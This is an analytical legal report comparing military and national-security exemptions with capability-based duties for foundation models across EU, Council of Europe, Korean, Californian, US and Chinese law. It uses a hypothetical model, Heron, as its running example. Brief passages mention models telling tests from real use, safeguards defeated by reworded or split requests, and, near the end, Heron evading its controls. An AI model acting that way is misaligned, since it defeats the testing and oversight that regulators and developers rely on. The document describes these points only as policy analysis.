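# Military Exemptions and Model-Capability Duties in the Regulation of Dual-Use Foundation Models

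## Foundation models, dual use and two ways to attach legal duties

A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people can adapt to many tasks. The most familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants. A bank, a hospital and an army can all build on the same model, so lawmakers who want to regulate it have to decide what their rules should apply to. A legal duty can attach to a use of the model, such as scoring loan applicants, or to something the model is able to do, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, regardless of who uses it. The choice matters most in defence. A law about uses can exclude military use simply by naming it, but that exclusion is harder to fit into a law about abilities, because the model can do the same things for military and civilian users.

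There is no settled term for the most advanced AI systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares three terms in use, which are not synonyms. US officials used "dual-use foundation models" in Executive Order 14110, which was issued in 2023 and revoked by President Trump in January 2025. EU law uses "general-purpose AI models" and imposes extra duties for those that carry "systemic risk". Many researchers and companies prefer "frontier model". Under the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a model counts as general-purpose if it displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream products. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended parts of the Act.

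### From training run to product

A foundation model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly the units of a neural network act on one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images or other data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" contains a broad range of information but is not specialised for any task. Post-training then refines the base model, for instance by training it further on radiology images or by rewarding the answers people prefer.

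Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training needs less computing power, though it still takes a good deal of human labour. A different organisation can do it, so a customer that could not have trained the model may still be able to change how it behaves.

Before an office worker can use the model, a developer or contractor still has to connect it to an interface, to filters that block harmful requests and answers, and often to tools such as web search. The model together with these additions is an AI system. In the experts' example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. The European Union's Act makes the same distinction, treating a model as an essential component of a system but not a system by itself. The distinction helps to determine which firm has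 which legal duties, since one may supply the weights, another build the system and a third use it. The additions also affect how dangerous the model is in practice, because tools can extend what it does and filters can restrict it.

Developers also deliver models in different ways. With an application programming interface (API), customers send requests to a model whose weights they never hold, so the developer can watch for misuse and cut a customer off. With an open-weight release, anyone can download the weights, and nobody can recall them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that users can also strip out the safeguards more easily and run the model where no one is monitoring it. A supplier can also hand over a physical copy, which is the likely route onto a network with no internet connection. The developer cannot monitor that copy either, though far fewer people hold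 it.

### The two senses of "dual-use"

In the older sense of the term, something is dual-use if both civilians and armed forces can use it. A model that identifies objects in aerial photographs can help an insurer count flooded houses and an air force find tanks. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, observes that dual-use AI is one of the biggest categories of AI that militaries buy, and that an army building its own would use the same techniques. She adds that it becomes hard to tell whether a system was created for military or civilian purposes. This makes any rule that depends on that distinction difficult to apply.

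In the other sense, dual-use means usable for both benefit and harm. A model that writes working code for a software company can also write malware for a criminal, without any military involvement. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2025), warns that people can misuse civilian AI in this way, for cyberattacks and for developing weapons. The US executive order also leaned toward this sense. It used "dual-use foundation models" for models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health, regardless of the customer.

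The two senses of dual use overlap, since an ability to design toxic chemicals is dangerous in a terrorist's hands and also of interest to a defence ministry. But a model can serve a military purpose without being dangerous, as when it drafts an army's payroll letters. Finabel (2025), a body that works on cooperation between European land forces, describes general-purpose technologies as intrinsically dual-use and complains that the lack of a shared definition makes compliance harder because requirements differ between jurisdictions. The civilian-and-military sense matters for the law of exemptions, while tests for dangerous capability concern benefit and harm.

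### A bank, an army and a classified network

A purpose-based exemption excludes a system or activity from a law because of its use, here for defence or national security. A capability-based obligation applies because of what a model can do, however it is used. Capability is hard to measure, so drafters may use a proxy such as the amount of computation used in training. Every such rule needs a trigger, a fact that brings the duty into force, such as a sale, a use, a compute total or a test score. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, call the choice between regulating models and regulating uses the key debate in frontier AI policy. They reject both and would instead regulate the large companies that develop the models.

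A hypothetical case shows how the two approaches differ. A company trains a model, Heron, that is good at reading documents and finding flaws in software. It sells Heron to a bank as part of a tool that assesses loan applications. It then licenses the model to an army on terms that allow military work, with one of the usual filters switched off, and a contractor builds it into a system that sorts intelligence reports. The army later copies the weights, which are the same in every deployment, onto a classified network that the company's staff cannot access. Suppose one country regulates uses of AI but exempts defence, another regulates models by capability with no exemption, and both take their duties from the European Union's AI Act.

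| Step | Law on uses, with a defence exemption | Law on capability, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Training ends, no customer yet | No duty, because nobody has put Heron to a use | The developer tests Heron for dangerous abilities, reduces the risks it finds and protects the weights from theft |
| Sale to the bank | The developer checks and documents the loan tool before selling it; the bank assesses the effect on applicants' rights and keeps a person in charge | The developer's duties continue, and it must track and report serious incidents; the bank owes nothing |
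| Licence to the army | No duty for the developer, the contractor or the army, so long as the system serves only defence | The developer owes what it owed before; a change to the model may call for fresh tests |
| Copy on the classified network | Still no duty | The duties remain on paper, but the developer depends on the army for any news of how Heron behaves |

Some of these entries depend on how the capability law is drafted. Its duties could begin when a model reaches a compute total or a test score, as in the top row, or only at the first sale. Under the European Union's Act, the model duties generally begin when the provider places the model on the market. Notification can come earlier, because a provider must tell the regulator within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk, and it may know that before training ends. Where a commercial sale triggers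 the duties, the order of customers matters. Heron went to a bank first, so the duties already applied when the army became involved. A model that a company built for one army alone might never trigger them.

The EU exclusion contains an exclusivity test, meaning that it exempts a system only if the system serves military or security purposes and no others. In Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify explains that even brief civilian use of a military system brings the Act into play. If the army lent its intelligence system to the police for a week, the police would then have duties like the bank's, even though nobody had built the system with those duties in mind.

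On the classified network, the law on uses imposes no duties. The law on capability does, but the company cannot fully perform them because it cannot monitor a model it cannot access, and an inspector without a security clearance cannot check the company's account. Someone inside the network would have to do the monitoring and checking, but a law that only imposes duties on developers does not assign anyone.

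Statutes mix the two approaches in practice. The EU AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to how they are used, and separate duties for general-purpose models. Its military exclusion is worded in terms of systems.

### What "testing" can mean

A law that orders a company to test its model may have any of several exercises in mind, and they answer different questions.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers try to draw out its abilities. They get around its refusals, give it tools and set it a hard task, such as finding the flaws in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

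A safeguard evaluation tests how well refusals, filters and monitoring stop misuse. Testers act as attackers, for example by rewording a forbidden request or splitting it into smaller steps, and both methods still sometimes work.

Fitness-for-purpose testing checks whether a system is reliable enough for one defined task in its real setting. For Heron, the test might be whether it ranks loan applicants accurately at the bank, or whether it flags the right intelligence report when half the data is missing.

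People who disagree about regulation often have different tests in mind. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues for evaluating the capabilities of models of every size, because a small specialised model trained on the right data can also be a weapon, and for testing what a model can do as well as what it knows. An opposing article in Tech Policy Press, *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, argues that the origin of the training data and its match with the job are a better guide than model size or computing power to whether a system suits its intended application. That argument concerns fitness for purpose, and even if it is right, it does not settle whether the model can help someone write malware.

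Performance on such tests before deployment does not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards, a weakness the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap". Models have also become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so tests could miss a dangerous ability.

### The two claims

Supporters of a defence exemption argue that a civilian regulator does not know how an army uses intelligence or chooses targets, often cannot see the relevant secrets, and has no authority over decisions that belong to the state's defence. The European Union's legislators gave reasons that concern authority, namely that national security remains the sole responsibility of the member states and that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Diplomats also have separate venues for military AI, including the United Nations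 General Assembly, the Security Council and the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, all listed in SIPRI's yearbook. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) makes the more sweeping historical claim that governments have taken authority over the national security applications of every dual-use technology that materially altered state power, whether it began in public or private hands.

On this view, an exemption need not leave military AI without rules, because defence bodies can set their own. The US government's AI Action Plan directs the Department of War and the intelligence community, together with civilian standards bodies, to refine their rules for trustworthy AI. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) offers guidelines for that task and calls for stronger testing of whether models are reliable and governable.

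Critics of the exemption argue that it may leave the most dangerous capabilities without any legal duty to assess them, because the capabilities that worry governments most are also the ones a defence ministry has most reason to want. Among these, *The LLM Mirage* lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and autonomous military functions. Outsiders also cannot easily find out whether defence bodies assess these capabilities voluntarily. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves defence rules out of its survey partly because governments frequently do not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell a secret rule from a missing one. According to *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, organisations that use foundation models for military intelligence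 and targeting have yet to show the rigorous development that would back up their assurances of safety and fitness.

These two claims are compatible, because the first is about who governs a use and the second is about who assesses a model. A person who accepts both would let the army alone decide whether Heron sorts intelligence reports or helps to pick targets, but would have a competent assessor, who might work for the defence ministry, test whether Heron can help a novice make a nerve agent before any customer receives it. A person can also reject both, by giving civilians a say over military uses while doubting that capability tests are worth the trouble.

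The questions overlap in places. An assessor who can block delivery to the army has some control over what the army may use, however that power is labelled in the statute. If the army trains Heron further on secret data, the altered model exists only on a network that most civilian assessors cannot access, so assessing it requires either the army's consent or evaluators with clearance.

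## How the EU AI Act excludes military and national-security uses

The European Union's exclusion for defence is in paragraph 3 of the EU AI Act's *Article 2*, which sets the law's scope. The first sentence keeps the Act out of areas that Union law does not reach and leaves the member states' powers over national security untouched. The second excludes AI systems that people sell, supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The third extends this exclusion to systems outside the Union whose output someone inside it uses for those purposes. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* gives the legislators' reasons and their answers to some mixed cases. Courts use recitals, the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law, to interpret its articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself.

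### The wording, phrase by phrase

A regulation cannot extend the Union's powers, so the opening words about "areas outside the scope of Union law" mostly restate what would be true anyway. The rest of the first sentence has more effect, because it protects national-security powers "in any event", including where a state has handed the task to a private company. It also does not mention AI systems, which matters for how it applies to models.

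In the second sentence, "where and in so far" makes the exclusion partial. It applies separately to three activities: placing a system on the market (supplying it in the Union for the first time), putting it into service (supplying it for first use, or starting to use one's own), and using it. The Act can therefore cover a product for one activity but not for another. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) give the example of a company that offers a facial recognition system for both law enforcement and national security. The company must make the system comply with the Act, but the Act does not cover an intelligence agency's use of such a system to gather intelligence.

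The Act excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, a test that is much stricter for sellers than for military users. A seller falls under the Act if even one of the system's several purposes is civilian. An army can still use an ordinary civilian product for defence, and under Recital 24 that use stays excluded. A firm selling to both police and national security agencies can therefore supply both with one compliant product. In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), Plixavra Vogiatzoglou concludes that such firms will have to develop at least two systems, one compliant and one not, but the recital does not require this. A second version makes sense only if compliance makes the product worse or more expensive for the agency, and Vogiatzoglou herself doubts that building one would pay.

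The exclusion covers systems used "with or without modification", so an army can retrain or rebuild what it buys. If it does so purely for defence, it does not take on the provider's duties that a civilian organisation would acquire by substantially modifying a high-risk system.

The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it depends on the purpose of the activity and not on who carries it out. A private contractor doing surveillance for an intelligence agency is excluded, as the agency is. The Act does cover police forces pursuing criminals and, according to the European Commission, the Union's own security agencies, such as Europol and the border agency Frontex.

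The third sentence extends the exclusion to systems that stay outside the Union but whose output is used there. The Act normally applies to foreign providers and users if the output of their system is used in the Union. Suppose a contractor in Virginia runs satellite images through its own software and sends the results to a European defence ministry. Without this sentence, the contractor would have to comply with the Act even though its software never enters the Union.

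### The Treaty basis and the Court's case law

In Recital 24, the legislators justify excluding both defence and national-security uses by citing Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of the member states. They add the argument from international law only for defence, and for national security they cite the agencies' operational needs and the national rules that already bind them.

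Opponents of the exclusion answered that the Act would not have interfered with national-security decisions. During the negotiations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)*, which several digital rights groups endorsed, argued that the Act sets basic product rules for a common market. On this view, a state could still decide whom to watch, and the Union would only require that the software be accurate, robust and secure. The argument is strongest for products that firms sell across borders and weaker for the Act's outright bans, such as the one on certain uses of live facial recognition, because a ban limits what an agency may do.

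The Court of Justice of the European Union has also limited how far governments can rely on national security. Its 2020 judgment in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about communications surveillance, defined national security as protecting the state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests, including against terrorism. The Commission's guidelines repeat this definition and note that it excludes road safety and the administration of justice. They also repeat the Court's warning that a government cannot escape EU law merely by taking a measure in the name of national security.

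Vogiatzoglou goes further and reads the judgment as confining the exception to purely governmental activity with no private company involved. On that reading, Article 2(3)'s exclusion "regardless of the type of entity" arguably contradicts the judgment, and the Court could narrow it if she is right. A good counterargument is that the Court was deciding how far existing privacy law reached, and legislators can give a new law a narrower scope than the Treaties allow.

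Her more practical objection concerns the border between national security, which the Act excludes, and public security, which it does not. The Court distinguishes them by how serious and specific the threat is, but a developer cannot know that when it puts a product on sale. Terrorism falls under both. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law makes the same point with the Pegasus spyware, which its maker nominally sold for national security but governments allegedly also used in law enforcement.

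The scope of "military purposes" is also unclear. The Treaty chapter on common defence policy, which Recital 24 cites, lists humanitarian and rescue tasks among the missions on which the Union may use military means. Yet the same recital lists humanitarian purposes among those that bring a system back under the Act. Soldiers who use facial recognition to register people at a refugee camp are on a defence mission under the Treaty, but the recital suggests that their purpose is not excluded from the Act. The Act has no definition of military purposes that would resolve this conflict.

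An AI system excluded from the AI Act can still be subject to other EU law. Data protection law has its own national-security exclusion, but according to Vogiatzoglou, the Court's limits on that exclusion still hold. If an agency's system uses personal data that an internet provider first collected, data protection rules and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights can still apply.

### From the 2021 proposal to the final text

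The exclusion widened during the negotiations. The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military systems. Later that year Slovenia, then chair of the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, circulated a compromise that added national security. *First Analysis of the EU Artifical Intelligence Act* (2024) concludes that the final text followed the position of the Council, which wanted a stronger exclusion to protect the member states' powers. Vogiatzoglou traces nearly the same wording to a 2021 draft privacy regulation, in which governments had tried to regain some of the power they had lost in the *La Quadrature* judgment.

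| Version | What the military clause excludes | What the research clauses cover |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, 2021 | AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" | No such clauses |
| Slovenian compromise, 2021 | AI systems developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes | AI systems |
| Final Act, 2024 | AI systems sold, supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification" | "AI systems or AI models" |

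The final text of the Act dropped the word "developed" from the exemption, so a system's origin does not decide whether the Act applies. A product designed for hospitals is outside the Act while an army uses it for defence, and one designed for an army is covered once a hospital uses it. Some official summaries do not reflect this change. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Frequently Asked Questions*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, uses similar words. A supplier who relied on either page could think that a product of military origin is permanently exempt.

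The Digital Omnibus left paragraph 3 of Article 2 unchanged when it amended other paragraphs of the article in July 2026.

### When a military system returns to civilian use

Under Recital 24, even brief civilian use brings a military system within the Act. Whoever uses the system for the new purpose must then make sure that it complies, unless it already does. The Commission's guidelines add that the user must verify compliance before the new use begins.

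When the army lends its Heron-based intelligence system to the police, detectives may want to use it to assess how likely a suspect is to offend. The Act treats that use as high-risk, if it allows it at all. High-risk systems need risk management, technical documentation, logs, human oversight, and tests of accuracy and cybersecurity, and their training data must be sufficiently representative. The police can do some of this themselves, such as running accuracy tests and putting an officer in charge. But the army trained the system on secret reports, so the police cannot find out whose data it contains or which groups appear in it too often. They cannot lawfully use the system for this purpose unless the army opens its files to someone both they and the regulator trust.

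The binding text supports this result, though less directly than the recital. A system's return to the Act's scope follows from the words "in so far" and "exclusively". The user's responsibility appears only in the recital, but Article 25 has a similar effect, because anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Many everyday uses would carry few obligations, since the Act leaves most systems alone. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties for fields such as policing to 2 December 2027, so until then a returning system mainly has to comply with the Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025.

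Critics say the return rule applies too late. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Tech Policy Press that by the time a system reaches civilian users, regulators cannot fully examine how its makers collected the data or what assumptions they built in. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX warned that systems trained on classified or biased data may fail civilian standards. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify replied that military AI is already governed, because procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory" for defence suppliers. Slijper doubted that these standards are enough for systems that keep changing and so need continuous monitoring.

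Gambula is right that defence suppliers have rules to follow, but his reply only partly answers the objection. A procurement test shows whether a system does what the army ordered. It may not show whether the training data represents a city's population, because the army had no reason to ask. A supplier's procurement records could still help a later civilian user if the army is willing to release them.

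Two projects supported by the European Defence Fund, the EU's programme for defence research, involve companies that work in both the military and civilian markets. FaRADAI, worth €18 million, involves the German firm HENSOLDT and develops AI that can adapt in military settings where data is scarce. EU-GUARDIAN, worth €13.5 million and led by Spain's Indra, automates the handling of cyber incidents on military networks. Indra also sells IndraMind for both defence operations and civil infrastructure. HENSOLDT makes mission computers that can connect military sensors to the avionics of civilian aircraft, although it says that nobody has deployed them for civilian purposes. Neither project shows that a military system has already moved into civilian use, but the return rule depends largely on these companies and their customers noticing when one has.

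EU institutions might not notice on their behalf. A Commission spokesperson told Tech Policy Press that the fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that". Gambula says there is no central oversight because the member states are sovereign. He suggests European defence standards as a common baseline, with each state making the final decision.

Defence officials also have reason to doubt that the exemption fully shields them from the Act. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* (2025) argues that such exemptions offer incomplete protection when the technology is inherently dual-use, because civilian rules shape the market from which armed forces buy. Even if an army is exempt from every duty in the Act, its suppliers may have designed their products with those duties in mind.

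### Does the exclusion cover models?

Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" but does not mention general-purpose models, for which the Act has separate duties. All providers of these models must document them, with lighter requirements for open-source releases. The heavier duties in the Heron example, such as testing for dangerous abilities, apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a threshold. The European Commission's examples of such risks include chemical, biological and nuclear attacks and large-scale cyberattacks. If the exclusion covers only systems, these duties could apply to a model that a company sells only to an army.

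The text strongly supports this literal reading. Recital 97 of the EU AI Act says that models should be "set apart from the notion of AI systems". Two neighbouring paragraphs of Article 2, on scientific research and on testing before release, exclude "AI systems or AI models", while the military clause mentions only systems. The Commission wrote that clause in 2021, before the negotiators added the chapter on models, but this does not fully explain the wording. The Slovenian compromise shows that the research clauses also once said only "AI systems", and models were later added to them but not to the military clause. The Court also reads security exceptions to EU law strictly.

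The wider reading starts from the first sentence of Article 2(3), which limits the Regulation as a whole. If a model exists only for a state's defence, supervising it could affect the state's powers over national security, whatever the second sentence covers. The reasons in Recital 24 apply to a model as much as to the system around it. It would be strange to exempt an army's targeting system while a civilian regulator supervised the model inside it. The missing words may also be an oversight in a long text that negotiators finished under pressure.

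The literal reading fits the wording better. The wider reading is most persuasive where a model duty would interfere with a defence decision, for example if a regulator ordered a developer to withdraw a model that an army was using. A duty to test the model before delivery interferes much less, because the army is still free to use the model it receives.

Official guidance does not settle the question. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines explain Article 2(3) over several pages but address only AI systems there. The guidelines are also non-binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

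The dispute makes little difference for a model that a developer sells to everyone, such as Heron. Its purpose is not exclusively military on any reading, so the model duties continue to apply after an army licenses it, while the army's own use remains excluded from the Act.

The dispute matters most when a company builds a general-purpose model for one army. The model duties depend on "placing on the market", which means the first supply of the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A paid contract with a defence ministry seems to fit that definition. The company could argue that a model made to order for a single customer was never placed on a market. If that argument fails, the company has all the model duties under the literal reading and none under the wider one.

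A ministry that trains a model itself and never supplies it to anyone else hardly needs the exclusion. The Act applies to models only when someone places them on the market, which the ministry has not done. It applies to systems that someone places on the market or puts into service, including for their own use, but the system the ministry builds around its model is excluded as long as it serves only defence. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, studies the similar position of AI companies that use their own unreleased models internally, and considers it an open question how far the Act applies to them. One of his arguments for applying it relies on the words "for own use", which the Act attaches to systems. A defence ministry covered by those words could still invoke the military exclusion.

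The model duties also apply only to general-purpose models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) finds that ESM3, a protein model that could lower the barriers to developing biological weapons, does not seem to qualify under the current rules. The paper attributes this to ambiguities in the Act and a narrow interpretation in the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models. A company that sold an army a similarly specialised model could therefore avoid the model duties without relying on the military exclusion.

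## Military exclusions in other AI laws compared

The EU's military exclusion refers to AI systems, and people disagree about whether it also covers models. Elsewhere, the Council of Europe's treaty excludes certain activities, South Korea excludes "AI" itself, California excludes a kind of risk, and Washington excludes a class of government computer system. China's rules for generative AI contain no military clause, but most military use falls outside them anyway.

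### What each law leaves out

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds states and covers "activities within the lifecycle" of AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The accompanying explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) includes building, fine-tuning, testing and operating a model among those activities.

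Separate clauses cover national security and national defence. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply" the Convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests. Under Article 3(4), matters relating to national defence "do not fall within the scope" of the Convention. A government may therefore choose to apply the Convention to its intelligence service, but the Convention does not cover its army. The drafters copied the defence clause from the organisation's founding Statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work. The European Commission's (2025) proposal that the Union conclude the treaty blurs the difference between the two clauses by also describing national security activities as "excluded from the scope".

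South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Article 4 excludes AI developed or used only for national defence or national security, as specified by presidential decree. The exclusion covers "AI", which the Act defines separately from "AI system". *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, defines AI as the electronic implementation of human intellectual abilities such as learning and reasoning. A bare model fits that definition, so the EU's argument about models hardly arises in Korea.

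The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor approved that September, regulates companies that train the largest models. It mainly addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines to exclude risks from lawful federal government activity. An analysis for the California Legislature lists this exemption among a set of amendments that also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The Act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. Neither provision exempts a model or a company from the Act as a whole.

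In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects and monitor it afterwards. The memorandum does not cover AI used as a component of a "national security system". A federal information-security statute defines that term by what a system does. It includes systems that are used for intelligence work, cryptology connected with national security or command of military forces, that function as part of a weapon, or that are critical to a military or intelligence mission. A system also qualifies if the agency protects it at all times under the procedures for classified information.

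China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reach a similar result without mentioning defence. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. An army that runs a model only for its own staff is therefore outside the Measures, as is a bank that does the same.

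### How strict the test is, and who applies it

Korea's exclusion is limited by the word "only", so a single civilian customer is enough to lose it, as with the EU's "exclusively". The Korean text is less clear about what must be exclusively military, because it joins "developed" and "used" with a dot that can mean "and" or "or". If it means "and", a commercial model that an army uses only for defence stays under the Act, because its developer had other customers in mind. If it means "or", the army's use is enough to exclude the model. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the exclusion as covering AI "used solely" for these purposes, which favours the "or" reading, though a summary of a draft carries little weight against the statute.

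The Korean Act lets the government decide by decree which tasks count as defence or national security. This gives suppliers more certainty than the EU's undefined "military purposes". It also lets ministers widen the exclusion, within the limits of the Act's wording, without returning to parliament. A civil society report from APC (2025) lists the exemption among the law's controversial parts, alongside the absence of banned uses and the weak penalties.

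The Convention's phrase "related to" is much looser as written. Almost anything a large cloud company does for an intelligence agency is related to national security, including work that also serves hospitals. The Council of Europe's explanatory report narrows the phrase by applying the exception "only if and insofar" as the activity concerns national security. Work on dual-use systems (here meaning those with both civilian and military uses) therefore stays covered to the extent that it has other purposes. Ordinary policing also stays covered, even when it addresses threats to public security, unless national security is at stake. But the report states that it is not an authoritative interpretation, so a government that wanted a wider exception could point to the treaty's text. Each government also makes the initial judgment about what its own security interests are.

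In the United States, a system can qualify as critical to a military mission even if it also has civilian uses. The statute excludes routine business software, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel tools, from the category of mission-critical systems, but not from the category of classified systems. An agency that runs its payroll assistant on a fully classified network could therefore treat it as a national security system, while the same assistant on an ordinary network would come under the memorandum. The agency that operates the system decides whether it is a national security system.

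In California, the contract clause matters more in practice than the word "lawful". A company can rarely tell whether a classified operation is legal, but it assesses the risks from its model, not the legality of its customers' operations. Under the contract clause, the parties themselves write the terms that can displace the Act, although the word "strictly" suggests that those terms prevail only if the company cannot obey both the contract and the Act. If the company relied on a vague confidentiality clause to stay silent, the state's Attorney General, who enforces the Act, could challenge this in court.

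### What applies in place of the excluded rules

During the treaty negotiations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023) objected that human rights treaties do not normally exempt national security. They allow states to restrict a right for national security reasons if the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. The final text partly meets this objection. It excuses states from applying the Convention to national security "with the understanding" that they follow international law, including human rights law, and respect their democratic institutions.

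Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) nevertheless calls the result a blanket exemption. That overstates the clause but is close to right about its practical effect. The clause recalls human rights duties that states already owed. It exempts intelligence services from what the Convention adds, such as measures for transparency and oversight suited to AI, and for accountability when a system does harm. Someone whom an agency wrongly flags with an AI tool can still rely on the right to privacy, but the Convention does not require the agency to reveal the tool's part in the decision. On a possible stricter reading, a state that breaks human rights law loses the benefit of the exception. The words "with the understanding" could support that reading, though drafters who wanted a firm condition could have used plainer words.

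For defence, the Convention does not repeat even that understanding. The explanatory report merely notes that international law still covers military AI.

In the United States, the Biden administration issued a separate framework for AI in national security systems in October 2024, with its own list of prohibited uses and minimum practices for high-impact uses. Such a framework can fit military work better than a general memorandum, but it is executive policy, so a later president can replace it without a vote in Congress. In a related field, China's Data Security Law of 2021 assigns the rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, so it at least identifies who must write the missing rules. The exclusions in Korea's Act and California's bill neither set separate rules for military AI nor assign anyone to write them.

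### The six points side by side

| Law | What it excludes | Test | Who decides | Substitute duty | When the use changes | Developer's own duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe, national security | Activities | "Related to" national security interests | Each state, in the first instance | Existing human rights law and respect for democratic processes | The Convention applies so far as the new purpose is something else | Depend on each state's law |
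| Council of Europe, national defence | "Matters" | "Relating to" national defence | Each state, in the first instance | None in the treaty; other international law continues | No express rule | Depend on each state's law |
| South Korea | AI | Only defence or national security | The government lists the tasks by decree | None in the exclusion | The exclusion ends; no rule on who must then comply | Survive if the model has civilian customers |
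| California | Risk from lawful federal activity; duties that conflict with a federal contract | "Lawful"; "strictly conflicts" | The developer, then the Attorney General and courts | None | The model never left the Act | Survive, apart from what the two clauses remove |
| US agency rules | AI inside a national security system | The system's function or classified status | The agency that operates it | Separate executive policy | The agency must comply once the AI runs in an ordinary system | None; agencies can impose duties by contract |
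| China | Development and use with no service to the public | Whether the public in mainland China gets the service | The provider, then the regulator | None in the Measures | The Measures apply once the service opens to the public | Survive for the public service |

### When one developer has a bank and an army as customers

Many of these differences do not affect the version of Heron that the bank buys. In Korea, that version fails the "only" test because it is sold to the bank. In California, the computing power used to train the model triggers the company's duties, regardless of who its customers are. The Convention leaves the matter to national law. Each state must declare whether it will address risks from private companies by applying the Convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures".

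The results differ when the army is the only customer. If the company had trained Heron solely for a defence ministry, Korea's exclusion would remove it from the whole Act, and the most important duty it would escape concerns capability. The Act's duties for "high-impact AI" apply to listed fields such as energy, health care, lending and student assessment, which do not include defence, so an army's use would rarely fall under them even without an exclusion. The amended Act also has a separate article on AI safety, which can apply in any field (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026). The draft decree set the threshold for this duty at 10^26 computing operations used in training, with room to add further risk criteria. *A Closer Look At Korea's Foundational AI Act* (Jeon, 2025) explains that developers above that threshold must assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and set up a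 way of handling safety incidents. A Korean company that built a model of that size solely for the army would have none of these duties under the Act.

California would treat the same model differently. A company that trained it only for the Pentagon would still be a frontier developer if the training passed 10^26 operations. When the company assessed whether Heron could help someone build a biological weapon, it could leave out the risk from the government's lawful use of the model, but not the risk that a thief or a disloyal contractor would use it. In practice both risks call for the same test, because a capability evaluation measures how much help the model gives, regardless of who receives it. The exclusion therefore removes a category of risk from the law but little of the testing.

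The more serious gap in California's law comes from the contract clause. Suppose Heron evades its controls on the army's classified network, and the company learns of it under a contract that forbids any disclosure. The Act would normally require the company to report a serious safety incident to the state, but that duty does not apply if the contract leaves no lawful way to report. The bank runs the same weights, so its copy may have the same flaw. No other clause in the table lets a defence customer remove part of a developer's duty for a model that civilians also use. The company must still publish its safety framework and assess its models, since a ban on disclosing one classified incident does not conflict with either duty. If the bank's copy failed in the same way, the company would have to report that failure.

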